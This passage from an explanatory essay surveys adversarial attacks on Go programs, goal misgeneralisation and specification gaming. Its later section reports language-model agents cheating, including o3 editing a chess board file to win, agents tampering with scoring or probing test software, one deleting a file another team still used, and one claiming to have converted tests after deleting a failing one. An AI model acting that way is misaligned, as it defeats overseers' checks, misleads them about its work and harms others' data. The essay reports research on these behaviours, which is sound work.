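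Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single graphics processor. Wang's team estimated that this was 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and a later estimate put it at 10%. The trick is simple to describe, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, even though KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals trained with it.

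### Rock, paper, scissors

Results like these make no sense if playing strength is a single number. Elo ratings assume that it is, and predict the chance that player A beats player B from the difference between their ratings:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the attacker twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the same website. He won even though a 97% win rate against KataGo would put the attacker about 600 Elo points above KataGo, which is itself stronger than every human. He also beat the pass attacker by more than 250 points both times. The attacker was at a disadvantage in these games because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. This probably made little difference, since it also did badly against versions of KataGo that it had not trained to beat.

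The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat a novice who beats the attacker. Mathematicians call such a relation non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. It arises here because the attacker trained to exploit one opponent's mistakes and never had to learn how to play against anyone who captures the inner group in time. Against such a player, it fails to capture the ring and is left with many badly placed stones.

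Human experts can do better than the attacker because they also know how to play Go. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then used its method without computer help. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. On a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there. He lost the other game because he had fallen too far behind elsewhere on the board, although he captured the ring. He even beat that program after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

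Programs built by other teams have the same weakness. Without training against either program, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo by capturing rings. These win rates are low, but a player this bad should never win. People have since used the method against ELF and two other programs, Sai and FineArt.

A person who lost a huge group this way would probably watch for rings in the next game. But KataGo's weights don't change between games, so the trick keeps working until somebody trains a new version.

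### Three attempts at a defence

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began training new versions in December 2022. He started 0.08% of the self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way, and later increased this to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo could beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games without any search, as *Adversarial policies in Go* reports. Wang's team then trained the attacker further against the new version. Its win rate recovered to 47% when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% when it used 100,000, and it still won by capturing rings.

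Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defences, training new attackers against each defended program. The table gives some of their results alongside those of the original attack. The last column shows the computing power used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of that used to train its opponent.

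| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training, relative to program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same | New ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
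| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | New ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The "gift" attack in the second row does not need a ring. The attacker arranges one of its dead groups so that KataGo needlessly adds a stone that lets the attacker capture two. Normally KataGo would capture one stone back, and the group would stay dead. But here the recapture would recreate an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. KataGo has to play somewhere else, and the attacker then makes a second eye. In one game this happened at moves 344 and 366, and the two gifts together turned KataGo's comfortable lead into a defeat.

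Wu found that KataGo's network makes the same predictions in these positions whichever version of the superko rule is in force. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 post about the research, he suggested that the network has overgeneralised. The rule makes no difference in well over 99% of positions, and similar-looking gifts are common and harmless in normal games. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects mistakes about rings.

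For the second defence, Tseng's team trained KataGo and the attacker in turn. Starting from the 2022 version, they trained KataGo against the current attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. When KataGo was being trained, 18% of the games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained on, and it kept beating the earlier ones, but it then lost to the next. Every attacker in the series captured rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A human would hardly notice these differences or find one variant harder to stop than another, but KataGo had to learn the variants more or less separately.

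The defence also weakened the program in normal play. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the longer version of the paper, reports that the undefended KataGo of 2022 won 66% of the games in a normal match against the final defended program, with both at 4,096 visits.

The arms race did make attacks harder. Tseng's team trained an attacker that had not taken part in it, using about 5% as much computing power as the defended program. The attacker won 81% of games against that program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. In contrast, the original ring attacker had quickly learned to beat an undefended KataGo with more search.

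The third defence was to change the type of network. KataGo and the other programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. In a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, each layer can directly combine information from any two points, however far apart. Tseng's team trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. At 32,768 visits it was about as good as top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original ring attacker, which had not trained against the transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

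That figure is less damning than it looks, because the transformer had far less training than KataGo. The attacker's total training was more than four times the transformer's, though most of it went into learning to beat KataGo. Its training after that took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer.

None of these programs could reliably defend against the attacks, but Tseng's team judge that an amateur could do so virtually every time, by capturing the group inside the ring, keeping the gift, or not filling in the last liberty of their own group. Pelrine also copied several of the newer attacks by hand. With one ring attack on the December 2023 version, he failed more than 20 times before winning at 512 visits. With the bigger ring, he won at 4,096 visits after only two failures. His gift attack worked only when KataGo used a single visit, and failed at 256 and 512.

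### A partly successful design

*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), by a team in Taiwan that does not include KataGo's developer, mixes the two types of network. It alternates convolutional blocks, which are good at local patterns, with transformer blocks, which can connect distant parts of the board. The team compared a ten-block network of this kind with a purely convolutional one of the same depth, both trained on a million games between strong human amateurs.

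The researchers then took 24 positions with rings from Wang's games and had each network play each one out 30 times against the original attacker. The attacker succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, found that the mixed design also improved normal play, raising the win rate on the full board from 53.6% to 60.9%.

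This is an improvement, but the test was much easier than the ones Tseng's team used, because nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo's own defence had already shown that beating an old attacker is little evidence that a network can resist a new one. The old attacker still won about a quarter of the games.

### Why rings?

Wu proposed an explanation in the 2023 online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He thinks KataGo's network learned a way of counting liberties that works for ordinary groups but fails for large rings.

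In a convolutional network, information spreads across the board a little at a time, like a message that people pass along a line. (Wu had also given KataGo some summaries of the whole board, but these do not trace which stones connect to which.) A natural way to count a group's liberties under this limit is for each stone to tell its neighbour how many liberties lie behind it. If stone *i* touches *ℓᵢ* empty points, its message to the neighbouring stone *j* is

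$$m_{i \to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k \to i}$$

where *k* runs over the other stones of the group that touch *i*. Each stone adds its own liberties to the messages that reach it. Take three stones in a row that touch 2, 1 and 3 separate empty points. The middle stone receives a 2 from one side and a 3 from the other, adds its own 1, and gets the right total of 6. The method also works when a group has branches, as long as the branches never join up again.

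In a ring, messages about the same liberties reach a stone from both directions. Suppose a large ring has six liberties, none of them next to that stone. Once the messages have travelled all the way round, those from the left add up to 6 and those from the right add another 6, for a total of 12. If the messages keep circulating, the count rises further.

An error like this can decide the game. Suppose the attacker's outer stones have eight liberties, so KataGo would need eight moves to capture them, while the attacker needs only six to capture the ring. KataGo then has to save the ring some other way. But if its network behaves as though the ring had 12 liberties, there seems to be plenty of time, and a move elsewhere looks better. Search does not necessarily correct this, because it uses the same network to judge positions unless it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

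Wu's evidence for this account is fairly good. When he edited positions to break the ring, KataGo's evaluation became correct again, even if the inner group was still completely surrounded. Wang's team found similar evidence inside the network by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The network's activity first diverged sharply at layer 26, in a few places, and training on attack positions changed the activity in those same places. Neither result shows that the network is literally adding up messages, and Wu was just over 70% confident in the general idea.

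He also stressed that large, vulnerable rings are rare. By his estimate they appear in fewer than one in a thousand games, and in top professional play a notable case comes up only every few years. A more complicated way of counting would take up part of the network's capacity and almost never help, so training is unlikely to produce it.

The transformer's defeat weakened the convolution part of this explanation. A transformer can pass information between any two points on the board, yet it misjudged rings too, even on a smaller 11 × 11 board. Tseng's team concluded that self-play was a likely cause. A program that plays only itself always faces an opponent with the same habits and blind spots. If it gives attacking a ring a low value, neither side tries it, and training never corrects the mistake.

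In idealised versions of self-play, a program provably ends up with a strategy that nobody can exploit, but real self-play has no such guarantee. A program learning rock-paper-scissors by always training to beat its latest version could cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors, beating its previous version each time without getting any better. KataGo shows that such loops can persist far above human level, although some researchers had argued that games like Go are mostly free of them at high levels of skill.

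Self-play can't be the whole explanation either, because the Taiwanese networks learned only from human games, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings and lost most of its games from the prepared positions. It was much smaller than KataGo's network, so the comparison is imperfect. But like KataGo and the transformer, it had probably seen very few large rings in training. The most plausible explanation is therefore that all these networks learned a shortcut that works for common groups, and had too few examples of large rings to correct it. Self-play is one reason those examples are missing, and the mixed network's better results suggest that a network's design also affects how badly the shortcut fails.

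People use shortcuts here too. A false eye is one that the opponent can eventually force the group to fill in. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for the two-headed dragon, a shape in which the group loops round and connects to itself. Its two eyes look false, but the group is alive. Wu says that this confuses human players at first, but that they usually pick it up quickly once someone explains it.

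KataGo needed thousands of examples and still did not learn the general idea, partly because rings vary so much. A ring may have a large eye, a small one or none, the group inside may be alive or dead, and every group involved may have a different number of liberties. Self-play covers the corresponding variety in normal Go reasonably well, but little of what KataGo learns there carries over to rings. Wu thinks each attacker finds one or two of the remaining flaws more or less by chance and settles on them, leaving many others undiscovered. Programs also need more examples than people do to learn Atari games and more than children do to learn language, but in Go an opponent can look for the cases the program has not learned.

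### Are the attacks getting harder?

Newer attackers do take more compute to train in absolute terms. The one that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took 3,671 GPU-days, about 65% more than the original attacker, and the last attacker in the arms race took 7,337. But KataGo's own training compute had nearly doubled in the meantime, so attacking the May 2024 version still took only about 9% as much compute as training it. A year and a half of training on attack positions had therefore not increased the compute needed to beat KataGo relative to the compute used to train it, though the attackers won less often.

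In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. Tseng's team therefore think a complete defence may be possible if researchers can find attacks with less computing power and train on many more of them, or if programs can learn to generalise better from each one. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating a program while it is in use so that an attacker no longer faces a fixed target.

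These tests cover KataGo only up to May 2024. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still calls the underlying problem unsolved because some rare combination of features can always defeat it. By August 2026 the KataGo project had also released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they play much better at almost the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. These networks have had far more development than the transformer that lost 78% of its games, so that result may not apply to them. Every defended version of KataGo looked safe until someone trained a new attacker against it, so finding out would require doing the same with these networks.

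## In what other ways do game-playing systems break or cheat?

The Go attacks worked because people looked for a weakness in KataGo. Other game-playing systems have failed after a small change to the game, without anyone trying to trick them, and some have collected enormous scores without really playing. These cases have different causes, and some are hard to explain if the systems only follow fixed patterns, though people often cite them all as proof that AI is rigid.

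### A paddle a few pixels higher

In the Atari game *Breakout*, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, then one of the best reinforcement learning programs, on their own version of the game. They then tested it on altered versions without further training. In one, the paddle was a few pixels higher, a change that would hardly trouble a person. A3C averaged 0.6 points per game. When its input also showed which pixels belonged to the paddle, bricks, ball and walls, it averaged 11.1. The researchers' own program averaged 41.4.

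This is a failure under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. A3C learns to choose its next move directly from the picture on the screen. The paddle was always at the same height in training, so A3C gained nothing by learning what to do at any other height. Kansky's program instead learns small rules of cause and effect, such as that a ball changes direction when it hits a surface, and plans by working backwards from a point it could score. These rules still hold when the paddle's height changes or a wall appears in the middle of the screen. With the wall, the program averaged 35.2 and A3C averaged 9.6.

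The experiment has two weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues did not report how well A3C played the standard game, so we can't tell how far its score fell. A3C also had only 200,000 frames of practice, a thousandth of what DQN had on each Atari game. More practice would probably have improved its play, but not necessarily when the paddle was at a height it had never seen.

### Running past the coin

A3C mostly just played badly, but the system in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) kept playing well while pursuing the wrong goal. In the game *CoinRun*, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. During training, it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles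 skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation.

Training could not have told the two goals apart. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each attempt at a level changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\, R\, \nabla_w \log p_w(\text{moves})$$

*R* is the reward for the attempt, *p* is the probability the network gave to the moves it made, and ∇ is the direction of change that would make those moves more likely. The goal affects this formula only through *R*. In the training levels, every attempt that reached the coin also reached the right-hand end, so *R* would still have been 10 if the engineers had made "reach the right-hand end" the objective. The weights would have changed in exactly the same way. The researchers used a more elaborate method, but it also uses the goal only as a reward.

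The agent then learns whichever goal is easier to learn. Moving right helps from the start of every level, while the coin matters only at the end.

The solution is to include some training levels where reaching the right-hand end doesn't get the agent the coin. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in 20 of 1,000 levels. An agent that always runs right, and never hits the coin by luck, now averages 9.8 points, while one that seeks the coin averages 10. That difference is small, but training can act on it. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of training levels made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agent learned to find coins everywhere. The obstacles in the original levels already varied a great deal, but this didn't help because the coin was always at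 the right-hand end.

An agent can also reach the coin without seeking it. In another test, from *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.5% for a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's value function gave high estimates near the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. The part of the network that chose the moves had learned something different. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the spot where its value estimate was highest.

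Here the system learned to pursue something that had always gone along with the objective its makers chose, as people also do. This contradicts the claim that an AI system pursues a fixed goal chosen by its makers. In some cases it is unclear whether the system was wrong. Langosco's team trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A person who had only been rewarded at yellow lines would also have had to guess whether the colour or the shape mattered.

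### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Human opponents can create unfamiliar situations on purpose. In *StarCraft II*, players build economies and armies and fight in real time, seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 each in December 2018. In January 2019, Komincz beat a new version in a live game.

Komincz did it partly by harassment. He repeatedly flew two strong units to the edge of AlphaStar's base, attacked, and lifted them out when the defenders arrived. AlphaStar kept turning its large army round to deal with them, which gave him time to build an army that could beat it. A good human player would probably have left a few defenders at home after the second attack. AlphaStar's network could carry information forward within a game, so its frozen weights did not rule out a better response, but training had evidently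 not taught it one.

Lack of practice may explain much of this. The new version had trained for only a week and, unlike the earlier versions, had to move its view around the map as a person does. DeepMind later trained AlphaStar in a "league" in which some programs trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues (2019) reported that this version ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official ladder.

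OpenAI Five learned *Dota 2*, a game between teams of five, by playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years against itself over ten months. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 7,215 games and lost 42, winning 99.4% of the time. Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 beat it at least once.

If those 42 defeats had been pure chance, they would have gone to nearly 42 different teams. But some teams must have won repeatedly, and we can't tell from the record whether they had found a weakness or were just very good. The record also contains nothing like the ring attack in Go, which a strong player could learn and then use to win almost every game. The public matches allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, which gave people fewer ways to create unfamiliar situations.

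### Automated searches for weaknesses

Thousands of teams playing at once are a kind of search for weaknesses, and a computer can do the searching more systematically. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, presents a method called MADRID and applies it to TiZero, a program that plays a football video game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas. For each area, it looks for the starting position with the ball there that gives TiZero the most trouble. The measure of trouble is called regret:

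$$\text{regret} = V(\text{reference team against TiZero}) - V(\text{TiZero against itself})$$

*V* is the average result for the first team named. Suppose that, from a given position, another team scores against TiZero in 70% of attempts, while TiZero scores against a copy of itself in 20%. If a goal counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the regret is 0.5. MADRID changes the position slightly, measures the regret again, and keeps the new position if the regret has risen. The other teams included an earlier version of TiZero, so a high regret could mean that TiZero was doing worse than it had with less training. In the positions MADRID found, TiZero made offside mistakes and scored own goals.

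In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for a more basic failure in chess, making illegal moves. They trained 24 small transformers on written lists of moves, without showing them a board. The networks trained on the most games made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. At 99.9%, a network would get through 70 moves of ordinary play without an illegal one about 93% of the time (0.999⁷⁰).

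The researchers then wrote an opponent that made only legal moves. On each turn, it calculated how likely each option was to draw an illegal reply from the network, and played the one with the highest chance. Against most of the 24 networks, at least one attack of this kind succeeded nearly every time. One of the more robust networks, trained on 16 million human games, made an illegal move in about 38% of games that began with a familiar opening. When each side first made 30 random legal moves, the figure rose to 86%. The network had learned what people tend to play in common positions, and it followed the rules less reliably in positions people rarely reach. Most people would also make illegal moves if they had to play without seeing a board, but few would get through normal games as reliably as these networks and then fail so often in unusual ones.

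### Scoring points without playing the game

In *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, players get points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a reinforcement learning agent that found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, hitting them repeatedly. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

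Suppose that a good race takes three minutes and earns 1,000 points, while one loop around the lagoon takes nine seconds and earns 60. In three minutes, the boat can complete 20 loops and earn 1,200 points, so an agent whose only objective is points scores higher by circling than by finishing the race.

This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. It is easy to confuse with goal misgeneralisation, which is what happened when the *CoinRun* agent scored badly on a sensible objective once the coin moved. The boat, by contrast, scored very well on an objective that did not match what its designers wanted.

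Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter (2018) found a stranger case in the Atari game *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Their program completed the first level and then made apparently random jumps. The game began to flash and award points instead of moving on to the next level, and the program finished with a score of almost a million. DeepMind's human tester averaged about 13,000. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported this bug before, although the game was decades old.

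The makers did not know about the lagoon or the bug, so a system that could only repeat patterns they had put in would not have found either. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) argued that specification gaming comes from the same ability to find novel solutions that produced AlphaGo's surprising moves, which people admire. People call the result creative or broken depending on whether it serves what they wanted. This inventiveness is limited, since the programs found their tricks through huge amounts of trial and error.

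Designers can close a loophole by changing the objective, though they may open another. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer. If moving away instead loses as much reward as moving the same distance closer earns, each complete circle adds up to zero. A designer can make such a correction only after thinking of the loophole or seeing a program use it.

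### Cheating by AI agents

Language models cheat at games too. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but in 88% of runs it tampered with the software around the game, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to cheat in 36% of its 123 runs. The boat in *CoastRunners* had no information about what a race is for, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about chess and cheating, so ignorance of what people mean by "win" is a much less convincing explanation for their behaviour.

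Developers now usually call this behaviour reward hacking, and it matters most when models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

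| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

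All of these are large language models built with broadly similar methods, yet their cheating rates differ by a factor of almost 80. This suggests that those methods don't make frequent cheating unavoidable. Rates also vary widely within a single company. Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. So how much a model cheats probably depends a good deal on its developers' training choices. The exact ranking is less certain because the test is small. For Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

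No model in the table scored zero, however, and a low rate in one test may not carry over to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested six leading models working in teams. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. The habit also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had seen cheating accepted did it again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A model's cheating rate therefore depends partly on its situation, much as a *CoinRun* agent's success depends on where the coin is.

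Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating, but not reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. A strict instruction that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure cut this to 8.5%. Yet four models cheated more under some of the instructions. As with KataGo's defences, blocking one method left others available, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own software.

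All these figures also depend on detecting the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search its test records for cheating, and treats its results as minimum estimates because the search may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such judgements by planting shortcuts in the tasks that a program can detect when an agent uses them. This makes the count more reliable for the planted shortcuts, but agents may still find others.

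Severe cases seem to be much rarer in everyday use than in the worst test results. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests to a new format, but it had deleted a test that it could not get to work.

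## Do people have exploitable weaknesses too?

We need to know whether people fail in similar ways before we can conclude from a machine's failures that it lacks something human minds have. People tend to draw that conclusion when a Go program loses dozens of stones to a ring, or an agent runs past a coin. Researchers have tested people with the methods that work against machines, first with pictures and later with decisions.

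### Pictures altered to fool a network

An adversarial image is a picture altered, often very slightly, so that a network misidentifies it. In the best-known example, a change too small to see makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon.

Tiny changes can do this because they all push in the same direction. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 colour values, three for each pixel. Suppose a network calculates a "gibbon" score by multiplying each value by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker changes every value by *ε*, up where the weight *wᵢ* is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by

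$$\Delta_{\text{score}} = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

If the weights are about 0.001 in size and *ε* is 2, on a colour scale from 0 to 255, the score rises by about 301. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 1. Real networks are not this simple, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that they behave roughly like this when the changes are small. Anyone with a network's weights can calculate which way to change each value, but nobody has the weights of a brain.

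In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues used ten networks as stand-ins for the brain, because images that fool several networks often fool others too. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges, as the eye does. They showed 38 people altered pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and had them choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The alterations changed no colour value by more than 32 out of 255, which is visible but generally not enough to mislead someone with unlimited time.

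Any smudge makes a picture harder to recognise, so for comparison the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it. The original pattern misled two networks that they had not used to create the images 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down pattern hardly ever did. People also made more mistakes with the original pattern. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to use the same data, reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test, people who had to label an altered picture of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog chose the answer the researchers had aimed for more often than chance.

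Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They could look for as long as they liked before choosing which was more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

When no colour value had changed by more than 2, people's choices matched the alteration 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had not been used to make the images matched it 85.3% of the time. Averaged over changes of up to 16, the figure for people was only about 56%. When the researchers asked what a picture showed, people rarely misidentified it.

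The human effect is therefore real but very weak. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* casts doubt on earlier experiments that used more obvious kinds of adversarial image. When the researchers controlled for details such as which answers were on offer, people's agreement with networks fell to nearly chance, and the remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. This is less of a problem for the omelette experiment, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which question they were asked.

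### Finding the weak spots in human vision

Ordinary networks may be poor guides to where human vision is weak. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared them with networks trained partly on adversarial images, which makes a network harder to fool. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal.

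Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Changes of the same overall size designed with the more robust network made people choose something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. The changes averaged roughly 20 out of 255 per colour value, ten times the smallest ones in the omelette experiment. Changes still had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as they disrupted the robust networks' answers.

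It's debatable whether all these people were wrong. If most viewers see a bird in an altered photograph of a dog, perhaps it is now partly a picture of a bird. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by making changes so small that people with plenty of time still saw the original animal. Gaziv and colleagues found that varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, so a lack of time doesn't fully explain their viewers' answers. Even so, nobody had expected such small changes to an ordinary photograph to make people see something else.

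Other researchers have used brain recordings to design their attacks. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes altering human faces towards monkey faces, and the reverse, until primates sorted them differently. Random noise of the same size barely affected their choices. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues aimed their attacks directly at the activity of cells in primates' visual systems. The cells were about as easy to disturb as the units of robustly trained networks. Disturbing a cell does not necessarily make the animal misjudge the image, but the result suggests that human vision looks so much safer than machine vision partly because attackers seldom have this kind of access to the brain.

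### Steering people's choices

The closest human counterpart to the Go attacks targets people's decisions. The ring attacker practised against KataGo itself, but people are too slow to practise against. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead trained a small network to predict people's choices in a simple task. They froze this network, trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning, and tested the adversary on new people.

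In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face when a choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would give a reward, with the aim of making people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not just reward the target more often. The researchers had fitted their model to data from 484 people. In a test on 157 new people, the adversary got them to choose the target 70% of the time.

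It did this largely by hiding the other square's rewards. If a person is 90% likely to choose the target, a reward on the other square has only a 10% chance of being collected, and the person will probably never know it was there. The adversary first put rewards on the target until people favoured it, then used up the other square's rewards while people were unlikely to choose it. Like the ring attack, the method was specific to its victim. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm steered that algorithm 73% of the time, but steered the model of human choices only 58% of the time.

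Another task tested self-control. Over 350 turns, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about how a person was doing. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round a person received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the adversary chose how much to give back. If a person sends 10 units, for example, the adversary receives 30, and returning 10 leaves both with 20. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, sharply cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than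 a partner that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to equalize earnings, narrowed the gap between the two sides, so the method can also encourage cooperation.

Steering people does not require machine learning. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a hand-written rule entered in a competition with the same limits on rewards and 3,521 participants. The rule was based on the theory that people like regularity. Rewards on the target option followed an easily tracked pattern, which broke off whenever someone tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8% of the time. Those who strongly preferred one option earned 24.6 rewards on average, about what they would have earned by tossing a coin, while those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28. The organisers' paper,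 *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), nevertheless concludes that mathematical models of learning are ready for use in steering behaviour.

A 70% success rate is impressive when the adversary can't make one option better than the other, but it is much weaker than a 97% win rate against a superhuman player. People also couldn't see the hidden rewards, whereas every stone KataGo needed to count was on the board.

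### Beer bottles and cocaine

The adversaries in these experiments had to hide what they were doing. But some human and animal weaknesses can be exploited even when nothing is hidden, because the reward system responds to a sign of something useful rather than the useful thing itself.

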